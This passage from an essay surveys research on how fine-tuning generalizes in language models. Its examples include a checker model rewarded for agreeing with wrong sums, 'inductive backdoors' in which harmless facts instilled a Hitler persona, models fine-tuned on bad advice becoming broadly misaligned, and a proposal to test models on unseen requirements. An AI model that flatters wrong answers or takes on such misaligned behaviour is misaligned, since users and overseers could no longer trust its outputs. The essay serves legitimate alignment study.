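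In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to flawed feedback. They trained a small model to check other people's sums and often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. They labelled each training example with how easily its judge was swayed. They then asked the model to answer for a judge who couldn't be swayed, a kind of judge that never appeared in training. It accepted 22% of the wrong sums on average, compared with 48% for a model trained without labels. Three of the nine training runs showed no improvement, so models trained this way don't reliably use the label.

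Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, found that harmless examples can also have broad effects. They fine-tuned a model to use 19th-century bird names that are now outdated. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

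The model's behaviour changed broadly, but it implicitly inferred an extremely specific speaker. The size principle would favour Hitler as that speaker, because 90 random facts would almost never all fit him by chance. A learner can therefore infer a narrow hypothesis, much as Tenenbaum's players did with powers of two, and still do many things that nobody demonstrated.

In a milder, political example, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*) fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The models then expressed left-wing or right-wing views on subjects far from economics. Training on a preference for country music had similar effects.

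Predicting such side effects before training would be useful. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values from the document that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They measured how training on each value affected the models' support for 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (correlation 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activity when applying the two values predicted this better (0.45). Prediction is still far from perfect, but it seems to need information about the network that the written descriptions don't contain.

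### Whether only simple systems go wrong

Thorstad is sceptical of the danger. He accepts that goals may misgeneralize to some degree, but expects this to happen less as systems become more capable and train in more varied situations. An agent in a simple game may hoard keys and ignore chests, but any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. GPT-4o rejected the strategy when he suggested it. He adds that no known case is nearly as severe as arguments about human disempowerment require, and that many cases depend on very simple systems.

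The fine-tuning results count against the idea that simple systems are the main problem. GPT-4o, the model Thorstad questioned, became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about health or cars. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for the open model Llama-3.3-70B. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting its internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to between 21% and 24%. Even if a model can explain what is wrong with a goal, later training can still change its behaviour.

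Thorstad's point about severity holds up better. These models gave bad answers to questions, and most of Llama's answers were still not misaligned. The researchers had also deliberately trained them on harmful or risky material, which a careful developer would try to keep out. The bird names and economics answers are more worrying because a developer would have little reason to remove them. But answering as if the telegraph were new is much less severe than seeking power over people.

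### Testing on unseen requirements

If nobody can predict which goal a system will learn, developers can at least test it on things they didn't train it to do. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose breaking down what people want into many requirements, training the system on some and testing it on others. Each requirement consists of a way to score errors from 0 to 1, a source of test cases, and the highest acceptable average error.

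A separate requirement for avoiding hazards gives rare dangers more weight. A self-driving car that learns by imitating people can otherwise improve its overall score by predicting ordinary driving slightly better, even if it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. The requirement keeps good driving on wide roads from making up for a crash. In the house, "never bring a contaminated mug" could be a separate requirement with its own examples of contaminated mugs, however rare they are in ordinary demonstrations.

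The simplest version of the test estimates how much worse the system does on the whole collection than on the requirements it trained on.

1. Draw *N* fresh requirements at random from the whole collection, and *k* new test cases for each.
2. For each requirement, square the amount by which the average error exceeds the acceptable level, or record 0 if it doesn't.
3. Average these *N* numbers.
4. Do the same with *N* random draws from the training requirements, using new test cases, and subtract the second average from the first.

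The estimate is within ε of the true difference with probability at least 1 − δ if *N* is at least (8/ε²) ln(4/δ) and *k* is at least 1/ε. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, this takes 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 cases each. Including the training requirements, the test uses 70,120 cases. A second method needs fewer cases when ε is small, because it examines most requirements briefly and only a few in detail.

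The guarantee holds however developers train the system, as long as they don't change it in response to the test. But an error of 0.1 is large on this scale, because a system that failed one requirement in ten as badly as possible and met all the others would score at most 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements. A small difference is reassuring only if the system does well on its training requirements, because a system that fails everywhere shows no difference.

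No demonstrator could write thousands of requirements by hand, so a developer would have to generate most of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that faithfully represent what people want. If nobody who helps write them thinks of weedkiller, the learner could meet all 3,506 requirements and still bring the demonstrator a mug contaminated with it.
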